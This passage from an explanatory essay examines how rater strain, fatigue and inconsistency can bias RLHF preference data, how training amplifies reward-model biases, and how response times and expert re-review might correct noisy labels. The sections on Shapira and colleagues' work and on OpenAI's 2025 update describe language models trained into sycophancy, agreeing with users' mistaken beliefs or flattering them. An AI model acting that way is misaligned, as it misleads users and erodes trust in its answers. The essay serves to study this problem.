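Many raters work under time pressure, though they don't face emergencies. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a contractor on Google's Gemini whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the contractor had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. Raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

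The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union's survey may attract the most dissatisfied workers, so these figures could be too high for raters in general.

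Insecure work can also lead people to rate when they are tired. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, follows Katya, a worker at the data company Mercor. Katya's first project ended without warning within days. The next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with training due to start 45 minutes after signing. Katya accepted and worked until too tired to stay awake. The labels from the end of that night presumably went into the same dataset as everyone else's.

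Some of the material raters read is distressing. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which workers labelled toxic text so that a filter could learn to recognise it. Such safety labelling is a different task from choosing the better of two answers, but raters who compare answers can also meet prompts about abuse or suicide, because people raise these subjects with chatbots.

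### How strain could shift the ratings

These conditions might make raters careless, which would add noise, or they might change what raters like. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) develops the second possibility. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model.) The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters.

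They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control caused by the conditions of the work. They call the shift a "confound" when it changes the choice the rater records. Research on annotators has mostly examined lasting differences between people, such as their beliefs and backgrounds. A rater state shift is a change within one person, who might judge the same pair of responses differently after a month of grim material.

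Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift makes them more likely by d to choose a certain kind of answer. If p₀ is the share of raters who would choose it without any shift, the share in the data is

p = p₀ + f × d.

For example, suppose raters choose between a comforting answer and a practical one to a prompt from someone who has just lost a job. Unstrained raters choose the comforting answer half the time. If strained raters supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose comfort, the recorded share is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. Buying more labels doesn't change this share, because the extra votes for comfort grow in proportion to the total.

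The size of d would vary with the prompt. It should be near zero for a question about spreadsheets and larger for one about grief. A developer who checked only the average over all prompts could easily miss the larger values. If 5% of prompts concern distress, and d is three points on those and zero on the rest, the average moves by 0.15 points.

### From a small shift to a visible one

The reward model then absorbs the shift. Its score gap between the two answers changes by the difference in log-odds:

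ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12.

The same three-point change has a larger effect on the gap when raters already favour one answer. A move from 0.80 to 0.83 changes the gap by about 0.20.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from how it wrote before. If L is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/L) and rescales the total to 100%. A change in the score gap therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

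e^(change/L).

The table applies this to the change of 0.12. The last column assumes that the model originally gave the two answers equally often and gave no others. The values of L are examples, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't propose any.

| Penalty strength L | Odds of the comforting answer multiply by | How often the model gives the comforting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
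| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At L = 1, the model gives comfort exactly as often as the raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, a preference too slight to notice in the ratings becomes obvious in the model's behaviour.

A weak penalty amplifies raters' good judgment as well as their bias, which limits the damage. Suppose unstrained raters would choose one answer 73% of the time because it is clearly better, and strain lowers that to 70%. With a weak penalty (L = 0.1), the better answer ends up thousands of times as likely as the other in both cases. The bias matters most when unstrained raters would have little preference between the answers, as with tone.

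Multiplying the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3 also matters little if the model rarely gave that answer to begin with. An answer that originally appeared 1% of the time would still appear only about 3% of the time. Real training also falls short of the ideal result, and one reward model must fit a huge number of pairs at once, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

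### When training amplifies a bias

The mathematics of amplification is better supported than the claim about strain. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when training increases sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For a given prompt, they compare the average of e^(r/L) over answers that agree with the user with its average over answers that correct the user. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the first average is higher. If the penalty is strong, so that training changes the model only slightly, this condition reduces to whether the agreeing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones.

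The scores reflect the raters' preference for agreement or correction, but counting votes isn't enough to find its direction. That depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine-tenths of such pairs, and 1% in the remaining tenth, where the correction is excellent. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. To learn whether strained raters were tilting the reward, a developer would have to examine how strongly they preferred each answer, as well as how often.

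When the penalty is weak, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others. Training could then make agreement more common, even though answers that make corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

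This is good evidence that training amplifies whatever bias the reward model has, in either direction. The experiment involved no raters, so it doesn't show where the bias came from. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If that's right, paid raters who judge answers to strangers' prompts are less likely to reward a shared mistake than users who click a thumbs-up on their own chats, like those whose feedback contributed to OpenAI's flattering update in 2025.

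They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. This requires software that can reliably detect agreement. A similar correction for rater state bias would require knowing what kind of answer strained raters favour, and nobody has established that.

### Why 1,000 raters can count as 48

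Raters who share an employer, a manager and a stream of prompts may also make similar mistakes. This is a separate problem from the shift itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it with a standard formula from survey statistics. If N raters work in equal groups of n, each gives one label, and the labels within a group have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48.

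Correlation between raters makes the average less precise but doesn't change f × d. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and about 14 with an effective sample size of 48. A developer would have almost no chance of detecting a three-point shift in the smaller effective sample.

Hiring more people for the same groups hardly helps. Ten thousand raters in five groups still count as about 50 independent raters, and adding more can't raise the total above that. Dividing the original 1,000 into 50 groups of 20 would make them count as about 345. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. If each contractor were one group with a correlation of 0.1, these workers would count as at most 100 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters of language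 models, so the real number of independent raters could be much higher.

Agreement between raters, the usual check on quality, is also less reliable when they share working conditions, because those conditions can shift their judgments in the same direction. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce has the same flaw as Sophos's check of its alert filter.

### What the hypothesis predicts

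Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk guess that raters under long strain will shift toward preferring answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and leave advice until late. They reason that people use their own mood as information when judging quality, and that distress makes people seek closeness. Both ideas have support in psychology, but using them to predict a rater's choices is speculative. A strained rater with a quota might just as plausibly come to prefer whichever answer is quickest to check.

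They derive five predictions.

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Individual raters' records, which companies keep private |
| Models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual ones | Answers from public models |
| Models trained by different workforces differ most on emotional prompts | Models whose raters worked under conditions known to differ |
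| On prompts about distress, affected models give more validation relative to practical suggestions | The same |
| On borderline prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than stock refusals | The same |

Only the first prediction is directly about the raters. The other four are about the finished model, which could have the same style for other reasons. For example, its developer may have wanted an emotionally engaging product.

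The second prediction is especially easy to satisfy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast it with a model that developers have made equally warm on every topic, but few developers would want such a model. One of the OpenAI guides Cox saw asks for answers that are "appropriately warm", and warmth is more appropriate in a reply about a bereavement than in one about tax. Raters who were not under strain would therefore produce the predicted pattern if they followed that guide well.

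Raters' records would be a better test. The hypothesis would lose support if the mix of choices stayed stable over time once researchers adjusted for changes in topics, model versions and instructions. It would also lose support if individual raters showed no drift within a session, or if ordinary changes in the work explained any drift. It would gain support if drift remained after these checks and followed raters' recent exposure to sensitive prompts. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of exposure from that of a changing mix of tasks, ideally by comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions in an experiment.

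The planned pilot, a more modest study, would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and check whether software can reliably measure the answers' emotional style. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for one of Tulu 3's training stages. The pilot could therefore detect a style passing from one model to another, but not an effect of tired or distressed human raters.

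Existing research on stress doesn't answer the question either. Acute stress hardly changed people's preferences about money in the laboratory experiments, but those experiments induced stress with a mock interview, which is a poor substitute for months of reading about abuse. Most public evidence of psychological strain in data work comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how often the people who do that work also compare model answers.

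### Raters who change during the work

Direct evidence from simpler tasks shows that labels can change as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further options for unclear cases. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in a batch that overlapped with university deadlines. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, as people do when they stop thinking about each item.

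Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. By the sixth batch, the students were working more than twice as fast as in training, but most of the speedup came before agreement fell. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't.

Timing mattered much more. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. This could mean people judge more alike when they work at the same time under the same conditions. But later batches were more spread out, so fatigue and timing are hard to separate. Agreement of 0.98 is also so high that the students may have been talking to each other, and even if they weren't, it doesn't show that their labels were right.

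Some people's accuracy drops suddenly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 small images with known answers. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose that person as an example of drift, so the case doesn't show how common such declines are. If these declines are predictable, a manager could give work to whoever is least tired, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) does with simulated annotators.

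### Ratings that express no preference

Some ratings may not reflect any judgment that strain could distort. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater in RLHF data who scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

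Less extreme inconsistency was common. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. They also examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 57% of these to the lack of any real preference, and 32% to a preference made up on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another.

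Less consistent raters were also more lenient. In the dataset on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors lean in one direction.

Part of this pattern could come from the scale. A rater who scores everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent. People who rate at random average about 50, which looks lenient if most of the prompts are harmful. But random ratings still bias the average. If careful raters give a prompt 90 and a fifth of the workforce answers at random, the average is 82, and adding more raters from the same workforce won't bring it back to 90.

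Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the raters' inconsistency, so a company could not avoid it by screening applicants for those traits. They did not measure fatigue or stress, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Experts who disagree on principle

A developer might hope to solve these problems by hiring experts and giving them time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and had detailed descriptions of every point on each five-point scale.

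The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. On each of the eight qualities they rated, differences between the answers accounted for between 9% and 30% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. They disagreed more about answers on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm, than about answers on attention disorders.

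Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were consistently applying different standards. One gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for how well they stated the chatbot's limits, because so few reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither standard.

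Three psychiatrists are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would rate such answers, but their disagreement shows how a change in who does the rating could be mistaken for a change in the raters' state. The lenient psychiatrist's scores on that quality averaged 3.8 and the strict one's 2.1. If the lenient one did two-thirds of the rating in one month and a third in the next, with the strict one doing the rest, the overall average would fall by more than half a point, although neither had changed. Anyone looking for the effects of strain would therefore have to compare each rater's judgments with that rater's earlier ones. Some public datasets don't allow this because they don't identify who gave each label.

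## Using response times to weigh hurried judgments

A rating records which of two answers a person chose, but not how much better the person thought it was. Software can recover part of that information by recording how long the choice took. People usually choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two seem close, so several research teams have proposed using response times to estimate the strength of a preference. This is harder with hurried operators, because a deadline can make people choose quickly even when their preference is weak.

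### How evidence builds up to a choice

The proposals mostly rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology of how people choose between two options. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B and finds A better. In the model, the rater keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero, rises with points in A's favour and falls with points in B's. The total rises at an average rate v, with random fluctuations. The rater chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and B if it reaches the lower boundary, −a.

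The rate v represents the strength of the preference, and the boundary a represents the rater's caution. A cautious rater waits for more evidence, and so takes longer and chooses more consistently. If the random part has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the one developers already use to fit reward models, with 2av in place of the difference in scores. A reward model trained on choices alone therefore can't separate a strong preference from a cautious rater.

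### What a deadline does to the estimate

Suppose a deadline makes people settle for less evidence, so that a falls from 1.5 to 0.5 while v stays at 1. The average choice is the mean score when each choice of the better answer scores +1 and each choice of the other scores −1.

| | Unhurried (a = 1.5) | Hurried (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose the better answer | 95% | 73% |
| Average decision time | 1.36 | 0.23 |
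| Strength estimated from choices alone (2av) | 3 | 1 |
| Average choice divided by average time (v/a) | 0.67 | 2 |
| Product of the two estimates | 2 | 2 |

Both groups have the same preference, but choices alone make it look three times weaker in the hurried group. Dividing the average choice by the average time makes it look three times stronger, because haste shortens the times more than it lowers the average choice. Multiplying the two estimates cancels a:

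2av × v/a = 2v².

Halving the product and taking the square root gives v = 1 for both groups.

This works only if the developer groups the labels by condition and a is constant within each group. If the developer mixes equal numbers of hurried and unhurried labels, the same calculation gives about 0.85. The error is larger if people judged one set of answers in a rush and another set calmly, and the developer used only the ratio of choice to time. Every preference in the rushed set would then look three times too strong relative to the calm set.

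The model can also separate careless people from skilled people who are equally fast. Careless people with v = 1 and a = 0.5 take 0.23 units of time on average, and 73% choose the better answer. Skilled people with v = 4.35 and a = 1 take just as long, but more than 99.9% choose the better answer. It takes many choices to tell the two groups apart because individual times vary widely. In the unhurried group in the table, for example, the average time is 1.36 and the standard deviation is 0.98.

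### Learning one person's preferences

Much of the recent work starts from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's program has limited time to find out which of many options a person likes best. It shows the person two options at a time and estimates preferences by dividing the average choice by the average response time. That ratio is enough for one person with a constant boundary, since v/a ranks the options in the same order as v.

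Response times help most when preferences are strong. At a = 1.5, people choose the better option 99.8% of the time if v is 2 and 99.99% of the time if v is 3, so a hundred choices would hardly distinguish the two values. But the average response time is a third shorter at the higher value, 0.50 instead of 0.75. When the options are close, response times add little, but using them did not make the results worse in the tests.

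Li and colleagues tested the program using data from three experiments in which a total of 112 people chose between foods. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person, then used the fitted models to simulate choices and response times for the program's questions. They mention no deadline. Adding response times reduced the program's errors on all three datasets. Asking mainly about close pairs did worse, though it seems a sensible way to learn more from choices alone. Close pairs take longer to answer, and the program can't identify them in advance.

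The fitted boundaries show that caution varies between people even without a deadline. In one experiment, the boundaries ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5, so an estimate based only on choices would make the same preference look about three and a half times stronger in the most cautious person than in the least cautious one.

Li and colleagues also tried the calculation that multiplies the two estimates, and it performed well less consistently than the simple ratio. But each simulated person had a fixed boundary, so the test could not reveal the more complicated calculation's advantage. That calculation does have a weakness when people are nearly unanimous. If all 20 people choose A, the formula for choices gives an infinite preference. The researchers follow a convention that replaces 100% with 97.5%, which gives 3.7. If 100 of 100 people choose A, the convention gives 5.3, so the estimate depends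 on how many people answered. This matters for operational feedback, where approval or override rates are often above 95%.

### Tolerating errors in the times

If a developer estimates the average time wrongly, dividing by it passes the error straight to the preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by making a rough estimate of the preference first, for example from choices alone. They then use it to correct for the gap between the recorded times and the expected ones. For a single pair of answers with a = 1, the result is

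(average choice − (recorded average time − expected time) × rough estimate) / expected time.

Suppose the true preference is 1 and the estimate of the expected time is 20% too high. Simple division gives 0.83. If the rough estimate of the preference is also 20% too high, the corrected formula gives 1.03. The remaining error is small because it depends on the product of the two errors.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times, including those in a test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images, where a scoring program supplied the preferences. They mention no deadline. In other simulations, they varied the boundaries from 0.5 to 2.5. Adding response times reduced the value lost through wrong choices from 0.30 to 0.25 on their scale at a boundary of 0.5, and from 0.38 to 0.31 at 2.5. A simpler method without the correction did nearly as well (0.25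 and 0.32), so the correction improved the estimates of strength more than the choices.

Each simulation used a single boundary. If the boundary is unknown, the method learns v/a, which is harmless when a is the same for everyone. In a log that mixes calm and hurried operators, learning v/a would make the hurried operators' preferences look too strong.

### Comparing times only within a group

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the choices within a group, such as all those by one rater, from fastest to slowest, which avoids estimating the boundary. It then trains a reward model to score the chosen answer higher in every pair, with wider gaps for the faster choices. If one rater is in a hurry all day, that rater's times all get shorter, but on average the strongest preferences still produce the fastest choices.

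The simulations were based on the drift-diffusion model and divided the choices into five groups, each with a different speed. The table shows how often the trained model predicted new choices correctly.

| Information used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% |
| Choices, with times compared within groups | 77.7% |
| Choices, with times compared across all groups | 69.9% |
| Choices, with times shuffled at random | 67.2% |

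Comparing response times within groups added 1.4 percentage points, while comparing them across groups subtracted 6.4. A developer who isn't sure how to group the labels may therefore get better results by ignoring the times.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues also used response times recorded from people, in a dataset where 227 crowdworkers compared language models' answers. They grouped the times by rater, and they don't mention a deadline. The method performed poorly. The raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and justify their choices, and these steps may have hidden any link between time and preference.

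Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better signal than response time. Using agreement instead raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points compared with using choices alone. Agreement would be a weaker signal among hurried operators, who may all make the same mistake.

### Groups of people with different preferences

The majority choice can differ from the average preference even when raters are calm. Suppose three-quarters of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5), one quarter strongly prefer B (v = −3), and all have a boundary of 1. They will choose A about 55% of the time, but their average preference is −0.375, which favours B. Response times reveal the difference, because the raters who prefer B decide almost three times as fast.

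Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average preference of anonymous raters, even if each makes only one choice. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took, and average the results. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights.

| Decision time | Weight |
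|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

The method can be used without knowing the boundary in advance. It estimates the boundary mainly from the fastest responses, because people with a distant boundary almost never decide at once. It assumes that everyone shares the same boundary, which would be false in a workplace where some people have a minute to decide and others have five seconds. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for when boundaries differ.

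They tested the method on synthetic data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. It did as well as a version given the true boundary, while a method based on choices alone remained biased even with more data. They mention no deadline in their summary of these tests.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, model people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their model uses a few of a new person's choices to predict the next one, without retraining. They prove that a simplified version given only choices will mispredict some people, however many examples it gets. Choices compress strong preferences, as in the earlier example of v = 2 and v = 3, and a correction learned from one population doesn't fit everyone. Adding response times lets the model adapt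 correctly. Sun, Xu and Wei report improvements on synthetic data and on data from human decisions, but their summary doesn't mention deadlines either.

### When pressure changes more than caution

In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the boundary adds only random error, which a majority vote reduces. If eleven hurried people from the first example voted, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, as often as one unhurried person.

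Real pressure can also push people towards one answer. In the Melbourne packing experiment, people who were both stressed and out of time leaned towards "no". One way to represent such a lean is to start the total of evidence at −0.3 instead of zero, closer to the wrong answer. This lowers the share of people who choose the right answer only from 95% to 91% when a = 1.5, but from 73% to 38% when a = 0.5.

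Response times don't correct this error. The hurried people with the lean take only 0.18 on average, and multiplying the two estimates gives a strength of 0.56 in favour of the wrong answer. A developer would conclude that these people moderately preferred that answer.

Stress also reduced sensitivity in Melbourne, which could correspond to a lower v. If so, even a perfect estimate of v would describe what a person prefers under stress, not what they would have preferred with more time. None of these papers reports imposing a deadline, so they can't show whether a deadline changes only the boundary.

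A strong preference can also be mistaken. The crew of the USS Vincennes might have reported a descending fighter quickly and with conviction, and their speed would have given the error more weight.

### What else changes a response time

An interruption can make a strong preference look weak. Suppose an unhurried operator with v = 1 and a = 1.5 makes 20 choices that take 1.36 seconds on average, and a phone call adds 30 seconds to one of them. The average rises to 2.86 seconds, and the estimate of v falls from 1 to 0.69. ResponseRank is less vulnerable because it uses only the order of the times. The call would only move one choice to the end of the ranking.

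Recorded times also include the time spent reading the options and pressing a button. Li and colleagues estimated this at 0.1 to 1.9 seconds in the food experiments and found that ignoring it made little difference to their program. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in it have little effect on their method. But both results concern people with a fixed boundary. In the comparison of hurried and unhurried people, leaving 0.75 seconds of reading time in the average would lower the estimate of v from 1 to 0.80 for the unhurried group and to 0.49 for the hurried one. The error is larger for the hurried group because reading takes up more of their time. Reading time also depends on the length of the text, so a paid rater may take longer over a 500-word answer without finding the choice any closer.

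Skill makes people faster too. An experienced nurse may extract more evidence per second than a student, or may recognise the situation without comparing two options. Grouping labels by person keeps the nurse's speed from being mistaken for stronger preferences, but people also get faster with practice. The students who labelled tweets in Setswana more than doubled their speed within six batches, so a developer would have to group labels by date as well. Li and colleagues warn of bias against people who respond slowly, and with the weights in the table above, a person who takes two seconds has almost no influence.

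Inattentive clicks cause the opposite problem. Suppose operators have no average preference between approving and refusing, but 5% of the log consists of approvals that people clicked after 0.1 seconds without reading. Counting choices gives 52.5% approvals, which is nearly right. Weighting each of those clicks by 9.0 gives an average preference of 0.45, as strong as if 71% of attentive people had chosen to approve. The same clicks would also distort the estimate of the boundary, which depends on the fastest responses. Discarding very fast responses would help, but it would also remove some skilled judgments.

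Finally, a person may accept less evidence as a deadline approaches, so the boundary falls during the decision. With a constant boundary, fast and slow choices between the same two options are equally likely to be right. A developer with repeated judgments of the same case could check whether the slow answers are worse, in which case the simple formulas don't apply. A strict cutoff also replaces the time a person would have needed with the time the software allowed.

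### From experiments to operators' logs

None of these papers tests its method on live operational feedback. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, though recording them would take little effort. Some working systems already record them, such as one at Duke University that timed how long clinicians kept a blood-pressure warning open. The median time fell from ten seconds to six. If clinicians dismissed the warning just as often and were only reading it faster, dividing the average choice by the average time would still have made their objection to it look about 1.7 times stronger.

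Many operational judgments happen only once. A drug warning concerns a particular patient on a particular day, so there is no group of identical choices to average. A developer could combine similar cases, but would have to assume that doctors weigh the facts the same way in each. Takeovers of self-driving cars are even less suited to response-time analysis, because the log doesn't show when the driver noticed the problem.

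Permission prompts for coding agents look more promising, since developers answer many similar ones and the software can record when each prompt appeared. But people who approve by habit answer quickly and consistently, which is also how the model represents a strong preference. A direct test would give the same prompts to people with randomly assigned deadlines, then check whether the method recovers the same preferences from each group. Including some commands known to be dangerous would show whether the method also gives more weight to people's mistakes.

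## Judging again later, planted tests and weighting by conditions

A response time comes from the same hurried judgment as the answer, so developers can't use it to tell that a quick, confident answer was wrong. To find such errors, they need information from outside that judgment. They can have somebody judge the case again later, or plant cases whose answers they already know among the real ones. Once they know how error rates change with working conditions, they can also give less weight to labels made under conditions that produce more errors.

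### Triage decisions judged again

Triage nurses in emergency departments decide how urgent each new patient's case is, often amid crowding and interruptions. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues trained a model called KATE on nurses' decisions from 147,052 visits to two hospitals (*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, 2020). KATE predicts the right level from what the nurse knew at the time.

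The researchers first trained the model on the levels the nurses had assigned and looked for records where its prediction differed from the nurse's. An expert nurse and two emergency physicians then reviewed 19,652 of these records, with at least one of them judging each, and changed the level in 59.4%.

That figure overstates how often nurses are wrong, because the model had picked the records. For a fairer estimate, the three experts independently judged a random sample of 800 records with the nurses' levels hidden, then discussed their disagreements. They dropped 71 records that were too incomplete or that they couldn't agree on. On the other 729, the nurses were right 59.8% of the time. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* describes similar checks elsewhere, with accuracy between 58.7% and 76.9%.

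The nurses' errors leaned towards the middle of the scale. The table leaves out level 1, which had only five patients.

| Level according to the experts | Patients | Nurse agreed | Nurse chose a less urgent level | Nurse chose a more urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| 3 | 277 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 210 | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 92 | 23% | – | 77% |

Nearly all the errors at level 2 made the patient seem less urgent, though they could have gone either way. Errors at level 5 can only make the patient seem more urgent. If all level-2 patients were equally hard to judge, a vote among more nurses would make their labels worse. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports a similar pattern in children. Nurses gave a less urgent level to 81 of the 129 children a physician put at level 2, and a more urgent level to 279 of the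 572 at level 5.

Training on the corrected labels improved KATE's accuracy by 6.75% overall and by 17.13% at level 2. Its final accuracy was 75.9%, about the same as the individual experts, who matched their own group's final answer 75.3% of the time on average. So a single expert's correction can easily be wrong too. The same experts corrected the training labels and set the standard for the test, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Mednition, the company that makes KATE, paid for the study, and the test used old records, not live patients.

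Most of the nurses' mistakes probably stayed in the training data. If nurses were wrong on 40.2% of all 147,052 visits, about 59,000 labels were wrong, and the experts changed fewer than 12,000. The experts reviewed a record only if the model disagreed with the nurse, so they never saw the mistakes that the model had learned to repeat. Adding some randomly chosen records to the review would expose some of these mistakes.

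### What a later reviewer knows and doesn't know

A reviewer who knows how a case ended tends to think the ending was predictable, an error called hindsight bias. If a patient with mild indigestion turned out to be having a heart attack, the reviewer may decide the nurse should have seen it. If a hospital reviews mainly the cases that ended badly, a model trained on the reviewers' corrections will learn to treat indigestion as an emergency.

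Hospitals can largely prevent hindsight bias by not telling reviewers how a case turned out. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026), three senior physicians in Lille judged 657 cases without seeing the nurse's decision, later test results or the diagnosis. They still disagreed at first on 23.6% of the cases.

Reviewers who aren't told the outcome still lack what the nurse saw and heard. The Lille physicians read transcripts of the conversation between nurse and patient, which is more than most reviewers get. But only 0.9% of the department's visits had complete recordings, all from a handful of volunteer nurses, and Lansiaux and colleagues suspect that recording was easier in calmer moments. Reviews that rely on detailed records may therefore leave out the hurried decisions that most need review.

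*Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria* suggests that written records can omit a lot. Nurses and an expert team who assessed the same 252 children in person agreed on 97.6% of them. When two nurses and an expert judged 20,540 cases from records, each nurse agreed with the expert on about nine in ten. On the most urgent level, however, one nurse agreed with the expert 16% of the time and the other 68%. None of the 252 children seen in person was at that level, so the two methods can't be compared there. One remedy is to have the second judge in the room. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* sets out a plan for experts at seven centres to watch routine triage and record the correct level and the reasons for any mistake. Nurses may work more carefully with an expert watching, though, so the measured error rate could be too low.

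Review also takes time. KATE's records were more than three years old when the study appeared. That delay probably matters little for chest pain, but it matters much more where the right answer changes quickly, as with security alerts and coding agents. Reviewers then have to judge each case by the conditions at the time, which they can do only if someone recorded those conditions.

Outcomes can replace the second judge in some settings. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* used definitions of triage errors that experts had agreed on and software could check against patients' health records. It applied them to five years of visits to 21 emergency departments, far more cases than experts could read. But an outcome depends partly on the decision it is supposed to check. If a nurse rightly marks a patient as urgent, the patient may get treatment quickly, go home well, and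 look as if they were never in danger.

Harm can also be too rare to reveal many mistakes. In the intensive-care study of drug warnings, no injury followed 97% of the sound overrides and 84% of the bad ones, so the absence of an injury is very weak evidence that an override was right.

### Planted threats at airports

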